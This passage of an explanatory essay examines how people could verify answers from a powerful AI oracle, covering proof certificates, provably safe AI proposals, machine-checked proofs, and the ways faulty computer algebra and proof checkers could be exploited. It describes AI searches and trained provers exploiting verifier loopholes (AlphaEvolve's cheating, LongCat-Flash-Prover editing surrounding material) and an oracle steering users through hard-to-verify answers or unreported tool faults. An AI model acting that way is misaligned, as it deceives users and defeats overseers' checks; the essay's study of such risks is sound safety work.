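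The argument relies on 41 being prime, so the full certificate includes a smaller one for 41, and so on down. Vaughan Pratt proved in 1975 that every prime has a certificate of this kind, and that its length grows at most with the square of the number of digits. Finding one may be hard, since it means factoring the number just below the prime. (Since 2002, mathematicians have also known a reasonably fast test for primes that needs no certificate.)

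For some kinds of claim, nobody knows a certificate that is always short. Suppose a control panel has 100 switches and a long list of rules, such as "switch 4 must be on or switch 9 must be off". A source can prove that at least one setting obeys every rule by supplying one. But if it claims that exactly 6,204,118 settings do, listing them proves only that there are at least that many. The obvious way to rule out others is to try all 2¹⁰⁰ settings, which is more than a million trillion trillion. This counting problem is known as #SAT. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, mentions the general belief that its answers are hard to verify. However, a checker who can ask the source randomly chosen follow-up questions can confirm the count with only a tiny chance of error.

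A formal proof is a certificate for a general claim. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe finding one as a search through strings of symbols, where the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of only two symbols, there would be about a trillion strings of length 40. Breaking a proof into smaller steps helps because two independent halves of length 20 would leave only about two million strings to try. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for the proof language Metamath is only about 300 lines long, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. If the checker has no faults, people can use it to check proofs from a system that none of them understands.

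### Proposals for provably safe AI

George Necula's 1998 thesis proposed proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. A computer can check the proof before running the program, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program or the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to advanced AI and to the machines it might use. AI systems would discover useful methods, rewrite them as ordinary code and prove that the code is safe, but they would not be allowed to write the proof checker. People would write the specifications with AI help. Powerful chips would run only code that carried a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would make nothing without a proof of safety.

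According to Tegmark and Omohundro, people need to understand only the specifications and the checker, not the AI or its proofs. Their plan also depends on the hardware that runs the checker. They want devices that detect tampering, and a mathematical model of what an attacker could do to those devices. If the model leaves out some kind of physical attack, the proof doesn't cover that attack.

They call this the only path to controllable AI, and argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, since computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a capable enough system may find out how. This shows at most that a safe system has a proof of safety, which may be too long for anyone to find. A device with 300 bits of memory has more possible states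 than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a proof that went through them one at a time would be useless.

A DNA synthesiser also needs something that a login screen does not. The rule that nobody gets in without valid credentials concerns only the computer, but whether a DNA sequence is safe depends on biology. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, deal with this by dividing the task into three parts. (Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors.)

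- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. For the synthesiser, it would relate molecular structures to disease.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Here it would require the machine to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails.

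People still don't have to understand the AI or the proof. But they must trust the world model as well as the specification and the checking program, which is a much larger demand. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this minimum is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

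They therefore want world models that people can read and audit, but doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. They suggest that the model should instead allow for a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier should prove that a plan is safe for each. This is cautious, but few useful plans may pass if the set is broad enough to be realistic.

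*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are reliable within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside those limits. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer about physics, but no one can tell from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic. As they acknowledge, that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to establish by observation.

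Dalrymple took the idea to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme has run since mid-2024. One of its original aims was a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that it no longer made sense to fund a separate team to train AI for this work. Nora Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from that training to tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

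The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The work is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will only need to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, so part of the money goes to helping people audit both.

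### How far machine proofs reached in 2026

Writing formal proofs used to be the laborious part. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The proof ran to about 500,000 lines.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the review, a question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair, and the finished proof appeared in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a complete formal proof in Lean. A researcher gave them occasional high-level directions, such as which part to work on next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports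 that the proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems, making it more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

Reading the proof at one line per second without a break would take about five months, but nobody has to, because Lean checked it. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib. About 7% of the proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from early failed attempts, when the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. This doesn't make the theorem any less certain.

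The theorem was already known. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise it, thinks the result shows what formalisation can now do but reveals nothing about mathematics. Other machine-checked proofs from the same months settled new questions. Also in August, Claude proved a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study the primes. According to Anthropic, Claude had other agents look for counterexamples and re-prove the result from scratch, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. On 8 September OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid.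 It released a Lean proof with the announcement.

A mathematician who distrusts both companies can run the checker on these proofs. In mathematics, at least, AI systems can now answer hard questions in a form that people can verify without relying on the systems' honesty.

### What an accurate system must leave unanswered

A system might also earn trust by never being wrong, and declining to answer whenever it is unsure. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing, prove a limit on such systems. They use three definitions:

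- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, for every problem that a human can provably solve, it has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that an accurate and trusted system can't have human-level reasoning. The proof adapts the arguments that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used in the 1930s to find limits on proof and computation. Let A be a system that examines computer programs and may report that a program always stops, whatever its input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, whose input is a program P together with a record T of A's working. G does the following:

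1. It checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always stops. If not, G stops at once.
2. If so, G runs P on the input (P, T), and then gives a different output from the one P gave.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only after A has concluded that P always stops. Suppose A reached the same conclusion about G, and let R be the record of its working. Given the input (G, R), G would run itself on that same input and then give an output different from its own, which is impossible. So an accurate A can never report that G always stops, even though anyone who trusts A can prove it by the argument in the first sentence.

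Teaching A about G doesn't help, because the improved system has a new G of its own. Weakening the standard of accuracy doesn't remove the limit either. Even if a system always stops and may answer with probabilities that need only be within 25 percentage points of the truth, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time and on which the system must always abstain.

The theorem guarantees failures only on programs built around the system itself, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. The theorem also doesn't show that human minds can do something no machine can. The people in the proof do better than A only by assuming that A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, their "proof" about G may be wrong too. The theorem doesn't cast doubt on any proof that a system does supply, either. An oracle that answered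 only when a sound checker had accepted its proof would have to stay silent on some things its users could work out by trusting it, which seems a small sacrifice for never being wrong.

### Answers that are not theorems

Most questions people would want to ask a superintelligence have no formal statement to prove. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* discusses this problem in a dialogue about the proof-only oracle described earlier. The oracle outputs proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier turns each proof into a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob, the sceptic, agrees that this might work but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that was unproved at the time. Bob replies that AI safety researchers rarely know which theorem they need. He thinks such a box would put some branches of mathematics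 decades ahead, but his own field only perhaps a month ahead. If the oracle could also suggest theorems, it would again have many ways to influence what people build.

Many people would pay for a proof that a piece of software keeps out anyone without a password, so "useless" goes too far. According to a comment on the Arbital page, the box is also equivalent to a good solver for problems like the control panel with 100 switches. Its yes-or-no answers could determine a whole design, one switch at a time, but someone must first write down exactly what the design has to do. A commenter under *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* makes the same point about using a proof oracle to build an AI that is "helpful, harmless, and honest", since all three words would need formal definitions.

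Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that people could use to save the world safely, but only after checking it. A "pivotal" act is one big enough to end the danger from other, unsafe AI systems. The argument is roughly that any such act people can't already carry out must rely on facts that the AI has worked out and they have not, and that its effects pass through a world nobody fully understands, so people can't trace them all in advance. If they could, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the correct design for an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

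Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He cites practical experience of research and development, where checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field. He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly, without any single decisive step.

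Wentworth doubts that checking is so easy. He believes that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his home, he would find that it was worse than it needed to be in ways he had never noticed, because manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects the same to happen when people delegate safety research to AI. A commenter applies this to proofs. If an AI gave someone a proof that a certain refrigerator was the best one for them according to their own long-term values, they could check every step and still not know whether its assumptions about their values were right.

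Other commenters reply that a buyer doesn't need to find every fault in a refrigerator, as long as noticing its faults is easier than building a better one. This is a fair point about refrigerators, but Wentworth answers that a single property that is both essential to survival and hard to verify would be enough to block delegation to a dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky's claim rules out every possible checkable output, but the argument for it is too general to establish that. It assumes that people would have to foresee all of an output's effects, but a proof that a program has one important property can be useful even if they can't. Christiano's examples don't refute the claim either. Useful, checkable inventions are common, but none of them has had to end the danger from AI. The disagreement is largely about whether many modest improvements can add up to safety. One such improvement would be ARIA's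 verified firewall, which could make a power grid harder to attack. Engineers could check the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, but they would still have to decide what the firewall should block.

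## Why would a flaw in a mathematical tool matter to an oracle's safety?

Suppose the lying stranger now says that 8053 is 83 × 97. The claim is false, since 8053 is prime, and anyone who multiplies by hand will find out. But if the person checking uses a calculator that wrongly displays 8053 for this one product, they will accept the lie. They can check the claim without trusting the stranger only if they can trust the calculator.

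Sarma and Hay apply this worry to Oracle AI. Their argument takes up only a few sentences, but it rests on five premises:

1. The oracle's answers draw on a math oracle, such as a computer algebra system.
2. The math oracle returns wrong results for some inputs.
3. A system far more capable than its users could find those inputs.
4. The system could have a reason to use them.
5. The person asking could not tell.

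They conclude that a flaw that is harmless in ordinary mathematical work may be dangerous inside a more capable system. Such a system could carry out an intricate plan without the user's knowledge by giving answers that are hard to verify. They write that robust tools would leave it with "fewer loopholes to exploit". The argument needs every premise, so designers can block this route to harm by making any one of them false.

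### Would an oracle need mathematical software?

Sarma and Hay wanted an existing kind of software that researchers could study as an early form of oracle. They judged the obvious candidates, question-answering systems, to be poorly suited. These included IBM's quiz-playing Watson, the information panels in search engines, and Wolfram Alpha, which draws on a curated store of data. The technology varied greatly between systems, and Sarma and Hay doubted that the language-based ones would stay stable enough to become parts of an advanced AI. They added that these objections were not an argument against Oracle AI itself.

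Their analysis assumed that computer algebra would remain useful for several decades, and they saw little reason to think that machine learning would absorb it.

Sarma and Hay were right that general AI systems would use mathematical software as a tool, and that the question-answering designs of 2017 would not last. But by 2026, the general systems calling that software were language models, which are language-based question answerers, the kind of system Sarma and Hay had set aside.

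AI systems also differ in how much they need the tool. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) tested 15 systems on 133 research-level problems, with and without access to SageMath, an open-source computer algebra system. Access raised the share of problems solved by 9.7 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 1.5 to 27.8 points. Some of the benefit may have come from documentation search and repeated attempts, which were part of the same set-up. The best system, GPT-5.5, solved 67.7% of the problems without the tool and 75.2% with it. The strongest systems mostly reached an answer by reasoning and then made a few calls to check it, while weaker ones searched for an answer through long computations.

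An oracle might therefore do most of its mathematics without outside software. But a fault can do more damage in a tool used to check answers. An error partway through a calculation may be exposed when it leads to an absurd result, but work usually stops once a check has wrongly confirmed an answer. And when people use the tool to check what the oracle tells them, its faults matter even if the oracle never uses it.

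### Meeting a flaw by accident, or by searching

Computer algebra systems return wrong results for some inputs, and proof assistants have occasionally accepted false proofs. Sarma and Hay concede that the faults in computer algebra make no practical difference in the vast majority of uses, which is reassuring when people encounter a fault only by accident.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 security paper by Anderson and Needham, describes a fault in the cash machines of a large British bank. The bank stored each customer's PIN on the card in encrypted form, so that machines could check it while the central computers were busy at night, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. An honest customer would never have noticed, but a thief with card-writing equipment put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and took the money. He then taught others to do the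 same.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable programs, which have to work despite random errors and mistakes, from secure programs, which have to work even when an intelligent opponent repeatedly tries to make them fail in the worst way at the worst time.

To illustrate the gap between these standards, suppose that a tool is wrong on one input in a million. A researcher who asks it 1,000 unrelated questions has about a 0.1% chance of hitting a fault. A program that tries ten million random inputs will find about ten faults, and it can reuse any of them later. A search that learns from near misses would need fewer attempts.

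An AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to find flaws in a mathematical tool. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's own kernel.

### Can a system exploit a flaw without meaning to?

A flaw can skew a system's answers even if the system has no goals and therefore no reason to exploit anything. Karnofsky's model of such a system was a route planner. Suppose a clerical error in the map data gives a ten-minute road a driving time of one minute. The error raises the score of every route that includes the road, so the planner will send drivers that way whenever it can, without trying to deceive anyone.

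Researchers who breed programs by simulated evolution have often seen this effect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects their accounts. When Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim, evolution exploited flaws in the simulated physics. Researchers often didn't know a bug existed until evolution had exploited it.

The same thing happens in mathematics. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a separate evaluator scores their output. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes instead of genuine solutions. One kind of loophole arose when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a quantity being positive, but the evaluator tested only an approximate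 version of it at separate points.

A solution that passes a faulty check is more likely to be wrong when the question is hard. Suppose that one attempt in a million is wrong but passes the check. If one attempt in a thousand is a genuine solution, about 0.1% of the solutions that pass are false. If only one attempt in a billion is genuine, 99.9% are false. People would most want to ask an oracle hard questions. Giving credit for partial progress helps because it gives the search something to follow besides the loophole. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another set of experiments with AlphaEvolve, reports that without such graded scoring the search tends to stall or exploit the evaluator.

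Training can make a model repeatedly exploit a flaw that it first found by chance. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker accepts some of them, and training makes similar attempts more likely. If the checker accepts false proofs, training strengthens whatever led to them, though neither the developers nor the model intended it. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of how researchers test AI systems that write Lean proofs, such systems "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".

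*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) gives an example from the training of one such model. The automatic check confirmed that the target theorem was unchanged but let the model edit the formal material around it, so training rewarded cheating on a large scale. The developers wrote a stricter check and resumed training from an earlier point, after which the cheating was largely gone.

These cases show that a search can exploit a flaw without any intent, since the searches returned false answers only because those answers scored well. They don't show a system using a flaw to manipulate somebody. To steer a user, an oracle would have to choose among false answers according to what the user would do next, which requires a motive like the one Armstrong and O'Rorke assume.

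The objection also holds for systems whose training and operation don't favour answers that pass the faulty tool, since nothing pushes those systems towards answers that exploit the tool's faults. LawZero's Predictor might be one such system, because its developers would train it only for accuracy. This assumes the faulty tool doesn't supply the results treated as accurate.

### Plain errors and chosen ones

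Sarma and Hay consider that someone or something might exploit systematic errors in computer algebra on purpose, or that the errors might cause large accidents. An accident requires neither a capable opponent nor a motive. If a tool leaves out one of the solutions to an equation, an engineer may compare the remaining ones, pick the cheapest and build a design around it, and nothing in the finished design would show that an option was missing.

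Human and AI mathematicians also make errors that no tool caused, and these spread in the same way. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with a Lean proof.

Sarma and Hay suggest simple ways to limit the damage. Software could flag each step of a formal proof that relies on computer algebra and attach a rough level of confidence, based on what experts know about the tool's weaknesses. People might trust a result less if the calculation used the algebra system early, because more later steps could depend on it. They might trust it more if two systems with different designs agreed.

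These measures work best against accidental errors. Two separately written programs are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same input by chance, so comparing them will catch many faults. But a hostile system could look for a fault that the comparison misses and use it only where it changes the final answer. Confidence ratings would then mislead people, because a tool that is right on 999,999 of a million ordinary inputs deserves very little confidence on an input that the system picked to make it fail.

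### Would the person asking notice?

Sometimes a person could easily notice a tool's mistake. Anyone who doubts a calculator's answer to 83 × 97 can do the multiplication on paper. The less people can check for themselves, the more a fault in the tool matters, and long formal proofs are an extreme case.

In July 2026, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, another researcher traced the error to a fault in Lean's kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A false lemma deep inside a routine piece of engineering might attract none of the expert attention that a startling claim about a famous problem does.

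About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code. The Xena post advises readers to run certain tests on AI-written code before relying on it, and notes that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically.

An AI system is often the first to read a tool's output, which it then reports to a person. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator that changed a digit, shifted the size of the number or flipped its sign. The models tended to copy the wrong result, sometimes with an invented justification, and many did far worse than they had without a calculator. Warning them that the tool could be wrong helped a great deal. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a one-line warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

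Later models still miss faults that produce no error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on everyday tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and made one tool call go wrong in each trial. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing had gone wrong. Models trained to reason at length noticed fewer faults than their simpler counterparts, and an instruction to check each result made no difference. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, and the tasks weren't mathematical, so a capable oracle might do much better. Noticing more faults would protect the user from plain errors, but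 an oracle that notices a fault can also choose not to report it.

A second AI system gives less protection than it seems to if it consults the same software as the first. Snopov and Magai found that access to SageMath raised the average agreement between pairs of systems from 74.5% to 79.1%. Much of this increase may reflect more correct answers. But a fault in a shared tool could also lead two systems to the same wrong answer, and a user might take their agreement as confirmation.

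### What robust tools leave open

Even a perfectly sound tool would not stop the newspaper's oracle from starting a bank run. An oracle can manipulate people with true answers, or with forecasts that come true because people believe them.

Sarma and Hay call robust tools a counterpart to controls on the system as a whole, such as physical confinement, yes-or-no answers and running the oracle in a simulated world. None of these controls would reveal that an integral was wrong, and getting the integral right would not help confine the oracle.

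They also suggest that robust components might reduce the need for stronger controls. That is doubtful for an oracle that is actively looking for ways to influence its user, because it could use any that remain. It is more plausible for a search with no such aim. Repairing the check largely ended the cheating in LongCat-Flash-Prover, and once Sims's creatures could no longer exploit the simulator, they evolved real ways of moving. But in both cases the search could find genuine solutions. When those are very hard to find, most of the answers that pass the check could still be ones that exploit a remaining flaw.

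Sarma and Hay describe their arguments as "highly schematic" and independent of any specific technology. They don't estimate how likely the harm is, and they limit their analysis to mathematics. A sceptic can fairly reply that they have shown only that the harm is possible. To show more than that, someone would have to name a tool, a fault in it and a decision that depends on the result.

They were most worried about computer algebra systems, which they thought offered no such guarantee of correctness as proof assistants do, because a correct answer depends on many separate routines all working correctly. They considered proof assistants sound by design, meaning that the program's structure guarantees correct results.

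## Why are computer algebra systems weak as trusted tools?

A computer algebra system is a large collection of separate algorithms behind a single interface. Sarma and Hay write that this packaging gives a false impression that expressions have one precise meaning throughout the system. One routine may interpret a symbol one way and pass its result to another routine that interprets the symbol differently.

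In Harrison's 1994 lecture slides, *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems*, the user usually enters one expression, the system returns another, and the user is supposed to believe that the two are equal. Often they are equal only under a condition that the system leaves out. Even the textbook simplification of (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1 fails when x is 1, because the first expression becomes 0/0 and the second is 2.

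### A solution that isn't one

Sarma and Hay's first example comes from Ballarin and Paulson (1999), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Extending Provers by Computer Algebra*. Several systems, when asked to solve

(x − 1)² / (x² − 1) = 0

gave the answer x = 1. Putting 1 back into the equation gives 0/0, so 1 isn't a solution, and in fact the equation has none. When x is 1.01, the left side is about 0.005. It gets as close to zero as anyone likes but never reaches it.

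The mistake takes two steps:

1. Since x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), the simplifier cancels a factor of x − 1 and leaves (x − 1)/(x + 1).
2. The solver looks for a value of x that makes this new fraction zero, and finds 1.

The simplifier treats x as a formal symbol that doesn't stand for any number, so x − 1 is not zero and cancelling it is legitimate. The solver treats x as an unknown number, which could be 1. Ballarin and Paulson traced the error in Axiom, a system that labels every expression with a type. The labels didn't prevent the error, because the two routines used the same type with different meanings.

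The doctoral thesis *Computer algebra and theorem proving* (Ballarin, 1999) attributes such confusions to the design of the systems rather than the difficulty of the mathematics. It shows that a small extension fixes the problem in Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving sets of linear equations.

### Losing a condition

Calculus students learn that the integral of xⁿ is

xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

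as long as n isn't −1. If a user leaves n as a letter, computer algebra systems typically return the formula without the condition. At n = −1 it divides by zero, though the integral exists and equals ln x, the natural logarithm of x. Setting n to −1 before integrating gives the right answer, and setting it afterwards gives nonsense. Researchers call this the specialisation problem.

Consider the area under the curve between x = 1 and x = 2. When n is −1, the area is ln 2, or about 0.6931. The formula gives (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1), which works well for every other value of n:

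| n | Area according to the formula |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.7177 |
| −0.99 | 0.6956 |
| −0.999 | 0.6934 |
| −1 | 0/0 |
| −1.001 | 0.6929 |

Anyone who tested the formula on decimals picked at random would almost certainly conclude that it never fails.

Part of the trouble is how the formula xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) is written. At n = −0.999 its value is about 1,000.6934 when x is 2 and exactly 1,000 when x is 1, and only the difference matters. Both values grow without limit as n approaches −1. *Integrals of functions containing parameters* (Corless, Jeffrey and Stoutemyer, 2020) points out that the constant of integration, the "+C" that students add and then ignore, can be useful in computer algebra. Subtracting 1/(n + 1) from the formula gives (xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1), which approaches ln x as n approaches −1. A program would still have to recognise the special case n = −1 and take the limit.

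Whether anyone notices the lost condition depends on what happens when a program divides by zero. An error message is inconvenient but safe. Some systems, however, define any number divided by zero as zero, so that division always has a result. Lean's Mathlib and the main library of Isabelle both do this. With that definition, the formula at n = −1 gives

2⁰/0 − 1⁰/0 = 0 − 0 = 0

for an area that is really 0.693.

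This definition doesn't make Lean or Isabelle unsound. In a proof assistant, the integration rule is a theorem that requires a proof that n ≠ −1, so nobody can apply it at n = −1. The danger would arise if a proof assistant accepted the unconditional formula from an algebra system as a theorem. It could then prove that ln 2 is zero. Since its library already contains a proof that ln 2 is positive, this would be a contradiction, and by the principle of explosion every statement would become provable.

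Sometimes the system states a condition, but the wrong one. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2014), in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, asked Mathematica for the integral of e^(−pt) sinh³ t from zero to infinity. The first factor shrinks as t grows and the second explodes, so the area is finite only if p is large enough. Mathematica returned

6/(9 − 10p² + p⁴)

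for p between 0 and 1. The formula is correct, but only for p greater than 3. At p = 4 the area is about 0.057, as the formula predicts. At p = 0.5, which meets Mathematica's condition, the formula gives about 0.91 and the true area is infinite.

Kaliszyk and Wiedijk (2007), in *Certified Computer Algebra on top of an Interactive Theorem Prover*, got two different values for the same integral from Maple, a widely used computer algebra system. Maple gave 0.412 when they asked for a general formula and then substituted a number into it. It gave the correct value, 1.974, when they substituted the number first and asked for a numerical estimate. They say that all the major systems make errors of this sort.

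Ballarin and Paulson call an algorithm "sound" if it rests on a published proof of correctness, as methods for factorising polynomials do, and "ad hoc" if its design is less rigorous. Their main example of an ad hoc algorithm is definite integration. The usual method finds a formula for the integral and subtracts its value at one end from its value at the other, which can go wrong if the curve goes to infinity in between. For 1/x² from −1 to 1, this gives −2, although the curve lies above the axis and the area under it is infinite. Harrison's slides show Mathematica returning 0 for a similar integral.

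### The trio's determinants

In 2013, Durán and two colleagues encountered an unexpected error in a computer algebra system's whole-number arithmetic. They were studying determinants, which are numbers calculated from square grids of other numbers by multiplying and adding. Karlin and Szegő had proved in 1961 that determinants of a certain type are always positive. Durán and his colleagues conjectured an extension of this theorem and tested it by searching for negative determinants, which would refute it.

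One of them found counterexamples using Mathematica, but another checked them in Maple and found that they weren't counterexamples. The three rechecked their algorithms from scratch and concluded that one of the two systems had to be wrong. Mathematica then produced "counterexamples" to the 1961 theorem as well, and gave different answers when they repeated the same calculation.

The trio reproduced the fault with 14 × 14 grids of very large whole numbers. For one grid, Mathematica gave −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and then −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. The first version of the article, *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013), says they obtained the correct value, about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶², with both Maple and Sage. Mathematica's answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large. The trio had used whole numbers to avoid rounding errors and had trusted the results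 completely.

The trio reported the fault in October 2013. Wolfram Research, which makes Mathematica, acknowledged "a serious mistake", but version 10, released in mid-2014, still computed some determinants incorrectly. Lichtblau (2014), of Wolfram Research, explained the delay in an online discussion of the article. He said that a typing error in the code had caused the first example, and that version 10.0.0 corrected it. The typing error had hidden a deeper one, which the company learned of only in August 2014 and fixed in version 10.0.2. Lichtblau blamed a faster method introduced in version 9, though the trio had seen wrong answers from version 8 onwards.

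The faulty integrals were harder to fix. Lichtblau traced the wrong condition on p to a simple bug and corrected it in the development version. For another integral, the developers made the system return the input unevaluated, but it then stopped solving closely related integrals that it had been getting right. Lichtblau couldn't promise that every such repair would reach users, because changing one routine can break others that rely on it.

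Open code makes such faults easier to investigate, but doesn't prevent them. *Beyond the black box* (2016), a paper by developers of the open-source system SageMath, describes a past problem in which two of the system's determinant routines looked independent but relied on each other. The routine for whole-number determinants could reconstruct a determinant from its remainders on division by several primes. When a prime was large, the routine for finding the remainder used the code for whole-number determinants.

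People make mathematical mistakes too, and computer algebra can expose them. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, reviews published errors, including some of Brent's own, and considers how Maple or Sage might have caught them sooner. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (2022) checks a standard reference collection of formulas against computer algebra systems so that each can test the other. An algebra system can be very good at finding errors without being reliable for confirming that a formula is correct. A mathematician investigates when the system disagrees with a published formula, but probably nobody does when it wrongly agrees.

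### Four ways to join algebra to proof

If a proof assistant could use computer algebra safely, mathematicians would have both speed and certainty. Sarma and Hay sort the attempts into four groups, following Kaliszyk and Wiedijk:

| Arrangement | Examples | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A prover built on top of an algebra system | Analytica, Theorema | The whole algebra system |
| A common language for exchanging mathematics | OpenMath, MathML | The system that produced the result, unless the receiver checks it |
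| A bridge between two separate programs | HOL and Maple, Lean and Mathematica | Depends on the bridge |
| An algebra system built inside a proof assistant | Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's prototype | The proof assistant |

The first arrangement adds logic without removing any errors. Harrison notes that Analytica, written in Mathematica's language, relied on Mathematica's unsound simplifier. A common language helps two programs read a formula the same way, which could prevent some of the confusion over symbols, but it doesn't correct a false statement.

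Bridges between algebra systems and proof assistants vary most. Harrison gives a proof assistant three options for handling an algebra system's answer: trust it completely, trust it partially and tag the resulting theorem, or check it. A bridge can also work in the other direction. Adams and colleagues (2001) let people keep working in Maple while a prover called PVS checked the hidden side conditions of each calculation in the background and flagged any that failed. Unchecked side conditions are the reason an algebra system can give x^(n+1)/(n+1) as the integral of x^n without stating that n ≠ −1.

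In *Computer Algebra Systems and Theorem Provers*, Hurd divides the field differently and includes an option the table leaves out. Researchers can write an algebra algorithm inside the proof assistant, prove once that it always works, and then run it there. Hurd rates this as sound and efficient, "but very hard".

### The sceptical method

In *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, Harrison and Théry (1998) use Maple to search for solutions and the proof assistant HOL to check them. HOL accepts a result from Maple only after proving it.

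Harrison's slides work through an example, the integral of sin³ u from 0 to t. Maple proposes

−⅓ sin² t cos t − ⅔ cos t + ⅔

and HOL then has to establish that this is right.

1. HOL differentiates the proposed answer, which is far easier than integrating. The result is −⅓(2 sin t cos² t − sin³ t) + ⅔ sin t.
2. This should equal sin³ t, but neither program can simplify it to that. So HOL writes x for sin t and y for cos t, subtracts x³, and now needs to show that what remains is zero.
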